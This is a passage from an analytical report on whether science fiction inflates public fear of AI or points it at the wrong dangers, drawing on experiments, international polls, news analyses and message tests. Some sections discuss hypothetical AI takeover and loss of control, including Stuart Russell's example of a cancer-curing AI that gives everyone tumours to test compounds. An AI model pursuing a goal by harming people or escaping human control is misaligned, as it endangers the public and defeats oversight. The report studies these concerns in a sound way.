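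Neither the order of the questions nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. In an earlier test, Carpenter had also found that support for a campaign to ban the weapons stayed the same whether or not its name included "killer robots". With about 500 people in each half of the later survey, Young and Carpenter could have missed a small effect of question order, but probably not a large one.

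The exception was people who had seen a lot of science fiction. They were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and they opposed them more strongly if they had answered the film questions first.

The fans' greater opposition is a correlation, because nobody assigned them to years of watching science fiction, but the effect of question order among fans is experimental, because respondents got the questions in random order. That effect suggests that the films had left these fans with something a reminder could bring back, perhaps a fear but perhaps only a set of images and arguments. However, the result comes from a small part of the sample, and such results often fail to hold up when researchers repeat the study.

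Even if the finding holds up, opposing a weapon isn't the same as fearing AI in general. Someone could object to machines that decide to kill and still be happy to use a self-driving car.

In 2021, Bingaman and colleagues published the experiment that comes closest to supporting the inflation claim. As Brewer and colleagues describe it, people saw pictures of either menacing fictional AIs, such as Skynet and the Marvel villain Ultron, or harmless helper robots, and read text that presented AI as either social progress or a Pandora's box. Support for AI was lowest among people who got the menacing pictures with the Pandora's box text, and highest among those who got the helper robots with the social progress text.

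So hostile images from fiction can help turn people against real AI, at least when an argument comes with them. That combination is more like a newspaper article with a picture of the Terminator than like watching the film. The result gives Darling's colleagues in robotics a better reason to complain about such pictures than they had before, but it doesn't show how the film alone affects people.

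Text alone may have less effect. In a thesis on how the news presents AI, Obozintsev found that neither hopeful nor alarming framing changed people's opinions much. But participants' own written descriptions of AI suggested that they understood it partly through killer robots from entertainment. These results fit the claim that fiction misdirects fear of AI better than the claim that it inflates that fear.

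### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments showed people a whole film about a hostile AI and then measured their fear of AI. None tested repeated viewing, although people who blame Hollywood usually have in mind the effect of decades of films. Only Appel and colleagues checked whether an effect lasted, and they waited about two weeks.

It is also unclear how well the older results apply now. Appel and colleagues expected films to have less influence on people who already have a clear idea of a technology. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has much more experience to draw on than a student in 2015 did, so a film might now influence them less. But computers that hold a conversation used to exist only in fiction, and now that they are real, other parts of those stories may seem more believable too. The Jammu survey is recent enough to reflect this change, and two-thirds of its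 students said they were familiar with technologies like ChatGPT, but it can't separate the influence of films from other influences.

A good experiment would randomly assign adults to watch one film a week for six weeks, and would need at least four groups.

| What the group watches | Why the experiment needs it |
|---|---|
| Films with a hostile AI, such as *The Terminator* | These are the films that optimists blame |
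| Films with a friendly AI, such as *Short Circuit* | Thinking about AI for six weeks might change people's fear by itself |
| Equally violent films without AI | A run of violent films might make people more anxious about everything |
| Gentle films without AI | These show how fear changes anyway, for example because of the news |

The researchers would measure fear of AI before the first film, just after the last one, and again three months and a year later. They should mix the questions with others about crime, disease and the climate, so that participants don't guess the purpose. They should also ask at the start how realistic people think such films are. If fear then rose more among people who think the films are realistic than among sceptics, that would help to settle the direction of causation in the link in Nader's survey.

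The study would have to be large. A common rule of thumb is that an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect requires about 16/*d*² people per group, where *d* is the effect divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Appel and colleagues had about 28 people per group, which is enough only if *d* is at least about 0.75, a big effect for one film. An effect of 0.2 would require 400 people per group. A correlation of 0.06 corresponds to a *d* of roughly 0.12, which would require about 1,100 people per group, or 4,400 across four groups, before anyone dropped out.

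If the group that watched hostile AIs was still clearly more afraid of AI than the violent-film group after a year, step 2 of the inflation claim would be well supported. A difference that disappeared within three months would suggest that films only make people nervous for a while.

A finding of no effect would be harder to interpret. Most adults already know what the Terminator looks like, so a defender of the inflation claim could say that films frightened them long ago and six more could not make them more afraid. Researchers could partly answer this by also paying some regular viewers, chosen at random, to give up science fiction for a year. If films sustain the fear, these viewers should become less afraid. But if a film seen at 12 leaves a permanent fear, neither experiment would detect it. Researchers would have to follow children as they grow up, and any differences they found might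 not be due to the films, because parents who ban frightening films probably differ from other parents in many other ways.

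## Whether fear of AI follows fiction across countries and decades

Experiments may never detect how a lifetime of films affects one viewer, but the effect might still be visible across whole populations. If fiction drives public fear of AI, people should be less afraid in countries with friendlier stories about machines, and fear should rise after the stories get darker.

### Astro Boy and the Terminator

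Japan is the usual example of a country whose fictional robots are friendly. The most famous, Astro Boy, is an android with human emotions who first appeared in a 1951 comic by Osamu Tezuka. The common contrast between him and the rebellious machines of Western films is too simple. A scientist builds Astro to replace his dead son, rejects him because he can't grow, and sells him to a circus. Astro stays kind, while Mary Shelley's creature becomes a murderer after similar treatment. Other robots in the series are dangerous, and Japanese audiences also watch Hollywood films. Japanese fiction may well be friendlier to machines on the whole, but we can't confirm this from the counts of films and novels. Osawa and colleagues included 55 Japanese works in their survey, but chose them for variety.

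Early research on attitudes gave the contrast little support. In 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published a survey of 467 people in seven countries, which used 14 questions to measure negative attitudes towards robots. The Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests, and the Americans were the most positive. However, about half of the participants came from online communities devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so they were not typical of their countries.

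Karl MacDorman, Sandosh Vasudevan and Chin-Chang Ho compared academics at a Japanese and an American university in 2009. The Japanese academics had much more experience with robots. But on tests of automatic associations, both groups linked pleasant things more readily with humans than with robots, and weapons more readily with robots. MacDorman and colleagues suggested that Japan's enthusiasm for using robots has more to do with factors such as history, economic structure and government policy than with attitudes.

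In recent polls about AI rather than robots, Japanese adults do seem less worried than Americans. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on Pew Research Center surveys in 25 countries. In Japan, 28 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 50 per cent in the United States.

The figure for Germany was also low, at 29 per cent, although Germans have been watching Hollywood's killer robots for decades and a German film, *Metropolis* (1927), contains one of the first wicked robots in cinema. Friendly stories such as Astro Boy may explain why the Japanese are calm, but German calm needs another explanation. Italians, who also see plenty of American films, were as worried as Americans.

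The Japanese aren't especially fond of AI either. More than half said they were equally concerned and excited, while 28 per cent were mainly concerned and 16 per cent mainly excited. South Korea and Israel were the only countries where excitement was more common than concern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field, includes a survey question about using AI for companionship, which is closer to what Astro Boy depicts. Very few Japanese people were extremely excited by the idea, and 18 per cent didn't know what they thought, the highest share of any country in the survey.

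### Trust, jobs and familiarity

People might fear AI less where they trust their government to control it. The polling company Ipsos asked about this trust in 2025, and the Stanford report gives the results by country. The table compares some of them with Pew's figures on concern about AI from the same year.

| Country | More concerned than excited about AI | Trust their government to regulate AI responsibly |
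|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 31% |
| Italy | 50% | 50% |
| Britain | 39% | 39% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 76% |
| Germany | 29% | 49% |
| Japan | 28% | 32% |
| South Korea | 16% | 46% |

The idea that people worry more about AI when they distrust their government fits America and Indonesia but not Japan, where people trust their government about as little as Americans do and worry much less. People's feelings about AI may also affect their trust, since someone who thinks AI is harmless doesn't need much faith in regulators.

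Economic hopes have a similar problem. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* links excitement about AI to economic outlook, because the most excited countries, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tend to be those that most expect AI to help their economies. That makes sense where people have seen new technology arrive with rising incomes. But the excitement and the economic hopes could also both express the same general optimism.

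Expectations about jobs may explain more of the gap between Japan and America. According to a Stanford HAI report, more than 60 per cent of people in Japan and South Korea expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, while 67 per cent of Americans expected it to eliminate jobs. I would be wary of basing a law on these figures, because the chart the report cites for them shows answers to a different question.

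Familiarity with AI is another possible explanation for the differences between countries. The chapter on concern in Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* shows that in Greece, 20 per cent of people who are online almost constantly are mainly concerned about AI, compared with 52 per cent of those who are online less often. Use of AI at work is consistent with this explanation too. More than 80 per cent of employees in India, China and Nigeria say they regularly use AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America, although the online survey behind these figures overrepresents educated city dwellers in poorer countries. But familiarity can't explain the gap between Japan and America, because about half of adults in each country say they have heard a lot about AI.

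None of these explanations fits every country, and 25 countries are too few to separate their effects. Fiction could still be one of several influences. To find out, researchers would need to know what people in each country watch, not just which fictional robots are well known there.

### Alarm before HAL

Newspapers were printing alarming stories about thinking machines long before *2001* or *The Terminator*. Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* quotes examples from the late 1940s and early 1950s, when the first electronic computers were news. One warned that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control". Others predicted that people would become serfs or go extinct, or that machines would make many essential workers redundant. When a pilot version of a computer designed by Alan Turing went on public display, the press found it nearly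 as frightening as the atom bomb.

There was plenty of optimism too. Maurice Wilkes, who built the EDSAC computer, thought it might solve philosophical problems too complicated for people. Turing made fun of both sides. He wrote that a species outdone by machines should feel greatly humbled, then added that the pig or the rat might supersede us as well.

The alarm of the 1940s can't have come from later films, but it could have come from older fiction. *Frankenstein* had been in print for more than a century, and *R.U.R.* was a generation old. The word "monster" may echo Shelley, and Turing's joke alluded to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a society has destroyed its machines for fear that they would evolve to dominate people. But these headlines appeared soon after the computers themselves and the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so the alarm may also have been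 a response to real events.

### What the newspapers printed

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million *New York Times* articles published from 1986 to 2016. They found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, and paid three people to rate each one for optimism and label the hopes and fears in it. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period.

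The share of articles about AI that expressed fear of losing control of it more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. The newspaper associated AI with science fiction most strongly in the early 1990s, around the release of *Terminator 2*, but the fear grew mostly in later years, which weakens the case for blaming films. The later articles that Fast and Horvitz quote are about real people's worries, including a 2009 debate among computer scientists over limits on research and warnings by Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.

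Articles about AI also mentioned its role in fiction more often over time, which could support the inflation claim. But the evidence is weak either way. The raters marked only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, and Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if just one of its three raters saw that fear in it. They also gave Skynet and the film *Ex Machina* as examples of losing control, so a film review might have counted as a sign of public fear.

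Many AI scientists believe that journalists frighten the public with images from *The Terminator*. Researchers who called this belief the "Terminator Syndrome" tested part of it by using Google software to score news about AI from 1956 to 2018 as positive or negative. They found no support for the idea that the coverage was negative. This is useful evidence against the belief, but the software scored only words, so an article with positive text would count as positive even if it ran with a frightening picture. Fast and Horvitz add that ordinary sentiment analysis doesn't capture whether a writer is optimistic about the future.

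Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025), by contrast, argue that alarmist language in the news contributes to a fear of AI out of proportion to what it can do. They analysed nearly 70,000 headlines about AI. Most people see the headlines, so these may matter more than the calmer text underneath. But headlines alone can't show how readers reacted to them.

News coverage of AI may also have changed since 2018. In 14,752 American articles published between 2018 and 2024, the emotional tone became slightly more negative, while discussion of the future focused more on opportunities. Both changes look too small to have caused great fear.

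### A sudden rise in concern

Polls are better evidence of public feeling than newspapers. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans about their concern and excitement over AI since 2021, and its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* gives the results up to June 2026. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited.

| Year | All adults | Under 30 | 65 and over |
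|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 59% |

Nearly all of the overall rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT was spreading. By Stat Significant's count, the share of villains among AI characters in films has been steady for seventy years, so it can't by itself explain a jump of 14 percentage points.

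Films with AI characters have become more common since the 2010s, so the number of AI villains could grow even if their share didn't. But this growth took more than a decade, so it should have raised concern gradually. Instead, concern rose all at once and then stayed level for three years. The number of friendly machines on screen also grew at about the same rate.

*M3GAN*, about a murderous doll, and a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI both came out in American cinemas in 2023, and big hits like these might have reached more people than usual. But 14 per cent of American adults is about 36 million people. Only the biggest hits sell that many tickets in the United States, and almost every buyer would have had to change their opinion of AI.

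The best reply is that old stories start to frighten people once the technology is real. Someone who saw *The Terminator* in 1984 might have considered it fantasy for almost forty years, until a computer started answering questions in fluent English. On this view, a constant supply of dark films could produce a sudden rise in fear.

This is plausible, but the polls give it little support. People who were in their twenties in 1984 were around sixty by 2023, and concern rose by 16 points among those aged 50 to 64, only slightly more than the 13 points among people under 30. That comparison is rough, since younger people have seen the film too. The European figures are stronger evidence against it. Germans and the French know the same films and got the same chatbots, but between 2022 and 2025 the share who thought AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany and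 10 in France, according to Ipsos figures in Stanford HAI's report. This isn't decisive, because people can see more benefits in AI and also fear it more.

Even if the reply is right, it changes the inflation claim. The arrival of real AI would determine when fear rises, and films would make the rise larger without driving it.

Concern about AI among young Americans has kept rising, from 39 per cent in 2024 to 55 per cent in 2026, while it fell among people aged 50 to 64. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent over the same period. Experience with AI hasn't reassured Americans. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that chatbot use has risen substantially since 2024, but that more adults still expect AI to harm society than to benefit it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports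 growing use and worsening views.

In the newest national poll, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8 per cent too slowly. Wanting a slower pace isn't quite the same as being afraid, but it is close to the optimists' worry that the public will demand restrictions.

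In the same poll, 76 per cent of Democrats thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. Fiction is unlikely to explain this gap, because supporters of both parties grew up with the same Hollywood films. Trust in regulation is a more likely reason. In Pew's 2025 survey, 54 per cent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, but only 36 per cent of Democrats did, probably in part because a Republican was president.

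In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) describe the risk of AI escaping human control as "once the stuff of science fiction" and now a more pressing concern. They also note that leaders of AI companies are themselves calling for a slowdown, which could alarm even a person who had never seen a film about robots.

### Fiction as a mirror

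Szollosy (2016), in *Freud, Frankenstein and our fear of robots*, thinks that robot monsters express anxieties people already have, which reverses the usual claim that fiction causes the fear. He explains this with the psychoanalytic idea of projection, in which people disown a part of themselves that they dislike, such as their own violence, and imagine that it belongs to someone or something else. They then feel threatened by that person or thing.

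Szollosy argues that we project onto robots our fear of what science and industry are doing to us. In his account, we worry that we are turning into cold, efficient machines, so we imagine cold, efficient machines that want to kill us. He thinks this explains why these imagined robots look so much like people, even though an AI that wanted to exterminate humanity would find better tools than two-legged robots with guns. He connects *R.U.R.* to the industrial and wartime anxieties of its day and sees the same worries about war and lost jobs in today's headlines.

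A simpler reason for film-makers to use humanlike robots is that actors can play them. Projection is also hard to test because it can explain almost anything. Szollosy suggests in a footnote that people sometimes project their good qualities into robots, so a friendly robot would fit his theory as well as a murderous one.

The more general idea that fiction mirrors fear doesn't need psychoanalysis and is easier to check, but it doesn't easily explain the steady share of villains. If films reflected how afraid people are, that share should have risen and fallen with public fear over seventy years. In 2016, a few years before concern about AI jumped, Szollosy himself thought robots on screen were becoming more positive. He could answer that fear changes what the villains are like, not how many there are. Hammele's finding that the villains' threat shifted from physical strength to manipulation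 and networks would fit that answer.

Timing could help show whether films inflate fear of AI or mirror it, because fear should rise after the films if they cause it and before them if they reflect it. Even better evidence would come from a film supply that changed for reasons unrelated to fear of AI, such as a government lifting a ban on foreign films. If fear of AI then rose more in that country than in neighbouring countries, the difference would be hard to explain with Szollosy's account.

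The jump in concern in 2023 can also be used to test whether fiction mirrors fear. A big film usually takes several years to write, shoot and release, so those that studios began after the jump should reach cinemas from about 2025 to 2028. If fiction does mirror fear, these films should contain more hostile AIs than the films of the previous decade, or at least different ones.

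## The rival claim that fiction points fear at the wrong dangers

Even if films have never made the public more afraid of AI, people may have learned from them to be afraid of the wrong thing. Those who make this misdirection claim usually have one of three complaints in mind:

- Stories about humanlike robots distract people from biased software, surveillance and exploitation.
- Stories about evil machines hide the danger of capable machines with badly chosen goals.
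- Stories about AI reassure people, because the hero usually wins and because a picture of the Terminator makes a serious warning look silly.

The three complaints differ on which dangers are real, and evidence for one can count against another. They are easy to confuse because they are often about the same metal skeleton.

### Robots in place of software

In 2017 and 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence brought more than 150 experts together for four workshops on stories about AI. The resulting report, the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, says that "false fears may misdirect public debate". If people concentrate on humanoid robots, they may overlook problems that already exist, such as fragile digital infrastructure, biased or inaccurate decisions by software, and the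 loss of privacy. These problems are harder to turn into a gripping story. The report adds that people who picture only a robot taking a worker's job will misunderstand the future of work, because new kinds of business may change it too.

The report summarises what experts said at the workshops. It does not test whether people cared less about privacy after watching a robot film.

Isabella Hermann, who has argued that the needs of drama shape fictional AI, makes the complaint more forcefully. In *Beware of fictional AI narratives*, Hermann (2020) discusses the film *Ex Machina*, in which a robot called Ava makes a young man fall in love with her and then escapes. Hermann thinks the film is about men who feel threatened by intelligent women, not really about robots. In *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, Hermann (2021) explains that viewers who take such a film literally may argue about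 whether Ava is conscious and overlook the software that manipulates people in real life. That software is invisible and serves the political and commercial interests of others.

For Hermann, the real risks are that governments and companies use AI to score, nudge, discriminate against, exploit and watch people. She gives the example of Sophia, a humanoid robot that Saudi Arabia made a citizen in 2017. As a result, a machine could seem to have more rights than Saudi women. Debates about the rights of robots also distract from the badly paid people, mostly in poorer countries, who label data for AI systems or screen violent posts for social media companies.

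Her deeper objection is that a machine with a will of its own leaves nobody else to blame. If a bank's software unfairly refuses loans, people chose the data and decided to use the result. A viewer who thinks of AI as an independent character may not ask who those people were.

This is a good reason not to treat films as forecasts, but it doesn't show that films draw attention away from other dangers. People who argue about Ava's consciousness over dinner would probably not have discussed loan software instead.

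Several experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* also thought that popular culture distracts the public from what AI can currently do. One said that stories about superintelligent AI are vivid and easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* lists economic disruption, failures in life-critical systems and weapons in the wrong hands as real risks. It goes further than the interviewees by saying that people seem to worry most about power-hungry robots, a claim that can be checked against polls.

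### Evil machines and badly chosen goals

Emilia Javorsky works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of powerful technologies. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she says that when the institute began talking about the risks of AI, every article about its work had a Terminator in it. She says that people imagine a powerful AI with a "Machiavellian soul", but that real systems have no malevolence.

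The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* calls the fear of evil machines a red herring and says that the real worry "isn't malevolence, but competence". It compares us to ants whose nest is in the way of a hydroelectric dam. The builders flood the nest because they want the dam, not because they hate the ants. A very capable AI could treat people the same way if its goals differed from ours.

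Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the most widely used textbook on AI, uses the myth of King Midas to explain how the goals could go wrong. Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and his food and family turned to gold too. In an interview with Danny Fortson for *The Times* of London, Russell imagined asking a powerful AI to cure cancer. The machine finds millions of promising compounds and gives every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to test the compounds. This happens because the people who set the goal forgot to mention everything else they cared about, not because the machine is malicious.

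Someone who learned about AI from *The Terminator* could find this danger hard to see. They might look for signs of hatred and relax if they found none, or if the machine seemed friendly.

But fiction does contain the danger Russell describes. HAL kills because of conflicting orders, and Asimov's Machines take control because they follow a rule about harm too well. Russell himself illustrates the danger with an ancient story. His complaint therefore applies more to the few images that newspapers keep reprinting than to fiction in general.

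It is also unclear how much harm the mistake does. Someone who fears that a machine will turn evil and someone who fears that it will pursue the wrong goal could both want companies to test powerful systems and keep a way to switch them off. They would disagree more about what the tests should look for.

### Stories that reassure

In the films Boyd sorted by outcome, somebody stops the dangerous AI about four times as often as the machines win. Viewers could reasonably conclude that such threats are serious but that people always deal with them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named a related mistake "good-story bias" and applied the idea to human extinction in *Existential Risks* (2002). A disaster that killed everyone quickly and without warning would make a dull story, with no hero and no final battle, so people may underestimate how likely it is.

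A film can also make a warning sound less serious by association. Russell refuses to give an interview until the journalist agrees not to illustrate it with a picture of a Terminator. Fortson points out that the same newspaper had recently printed one beside a review of Russell's book. Russell does not object to all frightening films, and in 2017 he and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny armed drones hunt down student protesters and members of Congress.

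*Slaughterbots* met the same problem. In an interview that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, Russell recalls that when he showed the film to diplomats in Geneva, the Russian ambassador sneered that it was "just science fiction" and that nobody needed to worry for 25 or 30 years. Russell says manufacturers were starting to make and sell such weapons within a few years. However, an ambassador who didn't want a ban would have had reason to be dismissive whatever films he had seen.

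UniSC's *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths*, a 2025 comment from an Australian university, also begins its list with the tendency to think of human-level AI as science fiction, which it gives as one reason governments and the public disregard AI safety. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) connect this tendency to films. They credit *The Matrix* and *The Terminator* with helping audiences imagine a loss of control over AI, but suspect that the killer robots and charismatic heroes lead people to put an AI takeover in the same category as superhero villains.

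Fiction can also make people take a danger seriously. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, as one that raised public concern. They explain the difference by noting that nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities, and that millions of viewers remembered the bombing of the Second World War. If that is right, people might dismiss a film about AI because nothing like it has happened yet, and might find it less silly after a real disaster.

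### Which danger is the right one

The three complaints agree that films mislead people, but they disagree about what people would fear if the films didn't.

| Complaint | What the stories show | What people overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in place of software | Humanlike robots with minds of their own | Bias, surveillance and exploitation |
| Evil in place of bad goals | Machines that hate us | Capable machines that pursue the wrong goal |
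| Reassurance | A threat that heroes defeat, or a joke | How serious the danger from AI could be |

Suppose a woman stops worrying about Skynet and starts worrying about whether software will unfairly reject her job applications. Hermann would probably say she now understands AI better. Russell might agree that the software matters but say that she had pictured the largest danger wrongly and has now stopped thinking about it. Hermann sees talk of machines beyond human control as part of the distraction, but Russell thinks people need to discuss it properly.

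Russell and Hermann have some common ground. One of Russell's examples of a badly chosen goal is the software that selects posts on social media. Its owners want clicks on advertisements, and he thinks the software has learned to get them by promoting inflammatory posts and making people more predictable. Hermann could use the same example, though she would stress the companies that profit from the software.

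The reassurance complaint is the hardest to reconcile with the inflation claim, because it implies that the films leave people less afraid than they should be. Both could still be true of different people. One viewer might lie awake after *The Terminator*, while another laughs at it and then dismisses Russell's warnings too.

The Royal Society, by contrast, partly agrees with the optimists. Its report warns that exaggerated fears could stop people from adopting useful technology and lead to regulation that "suffocates growth and innovation". Its press release, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), begins by calling for more varied portrayals of AI to secure public confidence in it, which is close to what Thierer wants. But the report also says that fear can be useful. Some workshop participants thought that frightening stories about nuclear power had helped to make its engineers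 careful about safety.

### What people in Britain feared

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom for *Scary Robots*, several years before ChatGPT was released. They weighted the answers to represent the population.

The researchers first asked people who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend, and 622 answered. Of these, 42 per cent described something plausible, such as a computer that learns or makes decisions, and 25 per cent (156 people) mentioned robots. About 8 per cent expressed anxiety, with or without an explanation of what AI is, and some wrote only "scary" or "creepy".

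Cave and colleagues worry that people who think of AI as robots will concentrate on killer robots and neglect biased algorithms. That could happen, but a person who mentions robots may be thinking of a machine that welds cars. Three-quarters of the descriptions of AI didn't mention robots.

Next, the survey gave people a sentence about each of Cave and Dihal's four hopes and four fears. People rated their feelings about each one from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and the researchers counted scores of 1 to 3 as concern. People also used a similar scale to rate how likely each idea was to come true. The table shows the results for the four fears.

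| Fear | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Alienation | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Uprising | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 38% | 12% |

The survey doesn't support the claim that films have made rebellion the main thing people fear about AI. Uprising worried 45 per cent of people, which is still a lot, but it came slightly below obsolescence and alienation. Only 20 to 23 per cent of people in each age group expected it to affect them in their lifetime, compared with 33 to 40 per cent for obsolescence.

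The most surprising result is for alienation, the idea that we might come to prefer AI to human company. Only a fifth of people had heard of it, but half were concerned when they read about it, so people can evidently dislike a possible future without already knowing the story well.

The wording makes these comparisons less exact than they look. The sentence for obsolescence covered relationships and socialising as well as jobs, an overlap with alienation that Cave and colleagues admit was an oversight. The sentence for uprising was only that AI might enable computers to become "more powerful than us", with no mention of robots, malice or rebellion. Russell could have agreed with that, and some of the 45 per cent may have been worried about the danger he thinks films hide.

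The survey's eight sentences also left out bias and surveillance, the dangers that matter most to Hermann, so the results can't show whether people overlook them.

Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction when they described AI, about 2 per cent of those who gave a description. Six named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, about a robot boy who wants his human mother to love him, and two named *The Terminator*. Spielberg's film may have come up so often because of its title. Cave and colleagues say the number is too small to draw any conclusion from. As in Young and Carpenter's survey, people may also not name a film that influenced them. But nothing in the survey suggests that most people think of AI mainly as something from films.

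One finding counts slightly against the influence of newspaper pictures. British tabloids often print pictures of the Terminator beside stories about AI, and Cave and colleagues expected people with less education and income to see those stories. But 39 per cent of this group had heard of the uprising idea, compared with 47 per cent of better-off people. Men were more likely than women to have heard of it, perhaps because science fiction has mostly been aimed at boys.

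### What people fear now

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 60 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs. They also cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 77 per cent of Americans worried that people could use AI to cause political chaos, 71 per cent that it would put too many people out of work permanently, and about two-thirds that AI companions would replace human relationships.

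Political chaos and unemployment have little to do with *The Terminator*. Artificial companions appear in fiction, most famously in *Her*, but real ones now exist too. News reports about teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots have given parents a reason to worry that doesn't depend on any film.

Fear of losing control of AI also persists. Trippenbach and colleagues report it at about 60 per cent in various polls, roughly level with worries about jobs and relationships. People seem able to worry about all of these at once. A poll that asks about each danger separately can't show whether one matters more to people when they have to choose.

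### Jobs and children before extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out what would move people to act. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time, so they saw each message about three times. This method makes people choose between messages, whereas people who rate messages one at a time can call all of them important.

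Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, while those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. The existential risk theme came last overall and was worst or second-worst for most groups. It did a little better among people aged 18 to 24, coming fourth.

Even after four decades of *Terminator* films, the message closest to their plot was the least likely to make people want to sign a petition or contact a politician. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that films have fixed the public's attention on a machine apocalypse.

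It fits the reassurance complaint better, because people who associate extinction by AI with blockbusters might well find such a message unconvincing. But Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about a danger unlike anything in their own lives. The test can't separate these explanations from the effect of films. The result for weapons of mass destruction counts a little against the explanation about death, since those weapons also remind people of death. Lack of personal experience seems more plausible, because everyone knows what a job or a child is.

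The scores are relative, so last place doesn't mean that people are unconcerned about extinction. Someone terrified by all six themes would still have had to call something the least compelling. One message about an AI therapist did so badly that it lowered the score of the whole mental health theme, and with only three messages per theme, different wording might have changed the order. The test also measured what people said would move them. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility, not as a reason for political action.

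### Whether one fear crowds out another

The complaint about distraction assumes that attention to one danger crowds out concern about another. Some critics make the same complaint about experts' warnings. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, quotes an editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

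Crowding out would be easy to recognise in an experiment. Suppose people who have read nothing beforehand rate the danger of biased software at 7 out of 10 on average, and a similar group rates it at 6 after reading about human extinction. Worry about extinction would then have displaced some of the worry about bias. A rating of 7 in the second group would mean the new worry had been added without reducing the old one, and a rating of 8 would mean it had increased the old one.

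*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments of this kind, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep differences in style from affecting the results.

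The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table compares these people's views of immediate harms with the control group's.

| What people rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 |
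| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 |
| Impact if they happen | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 |

Crowding out should lower people's ratings of immediate harms, but only one estimate is negative. It comes from the second experiment, where people who read about catastrophe thought that immediate harms would have less impact. That result fell just short of statistical significance after an adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested, and it didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true effect in the third experiment between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so any crowding out was probably small.

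*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes the study as support for the idea that one worry about AI tends to bring others with it. Most of the changes fit that idea, but only the rise of 0.18 in the first experiment was clearly significant after the adjustment. The safer conclusion is that the two worries are largely independent.

Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read. This is consistent with the message test and counts against the idea that doomsday dominates people's thinking about AI.

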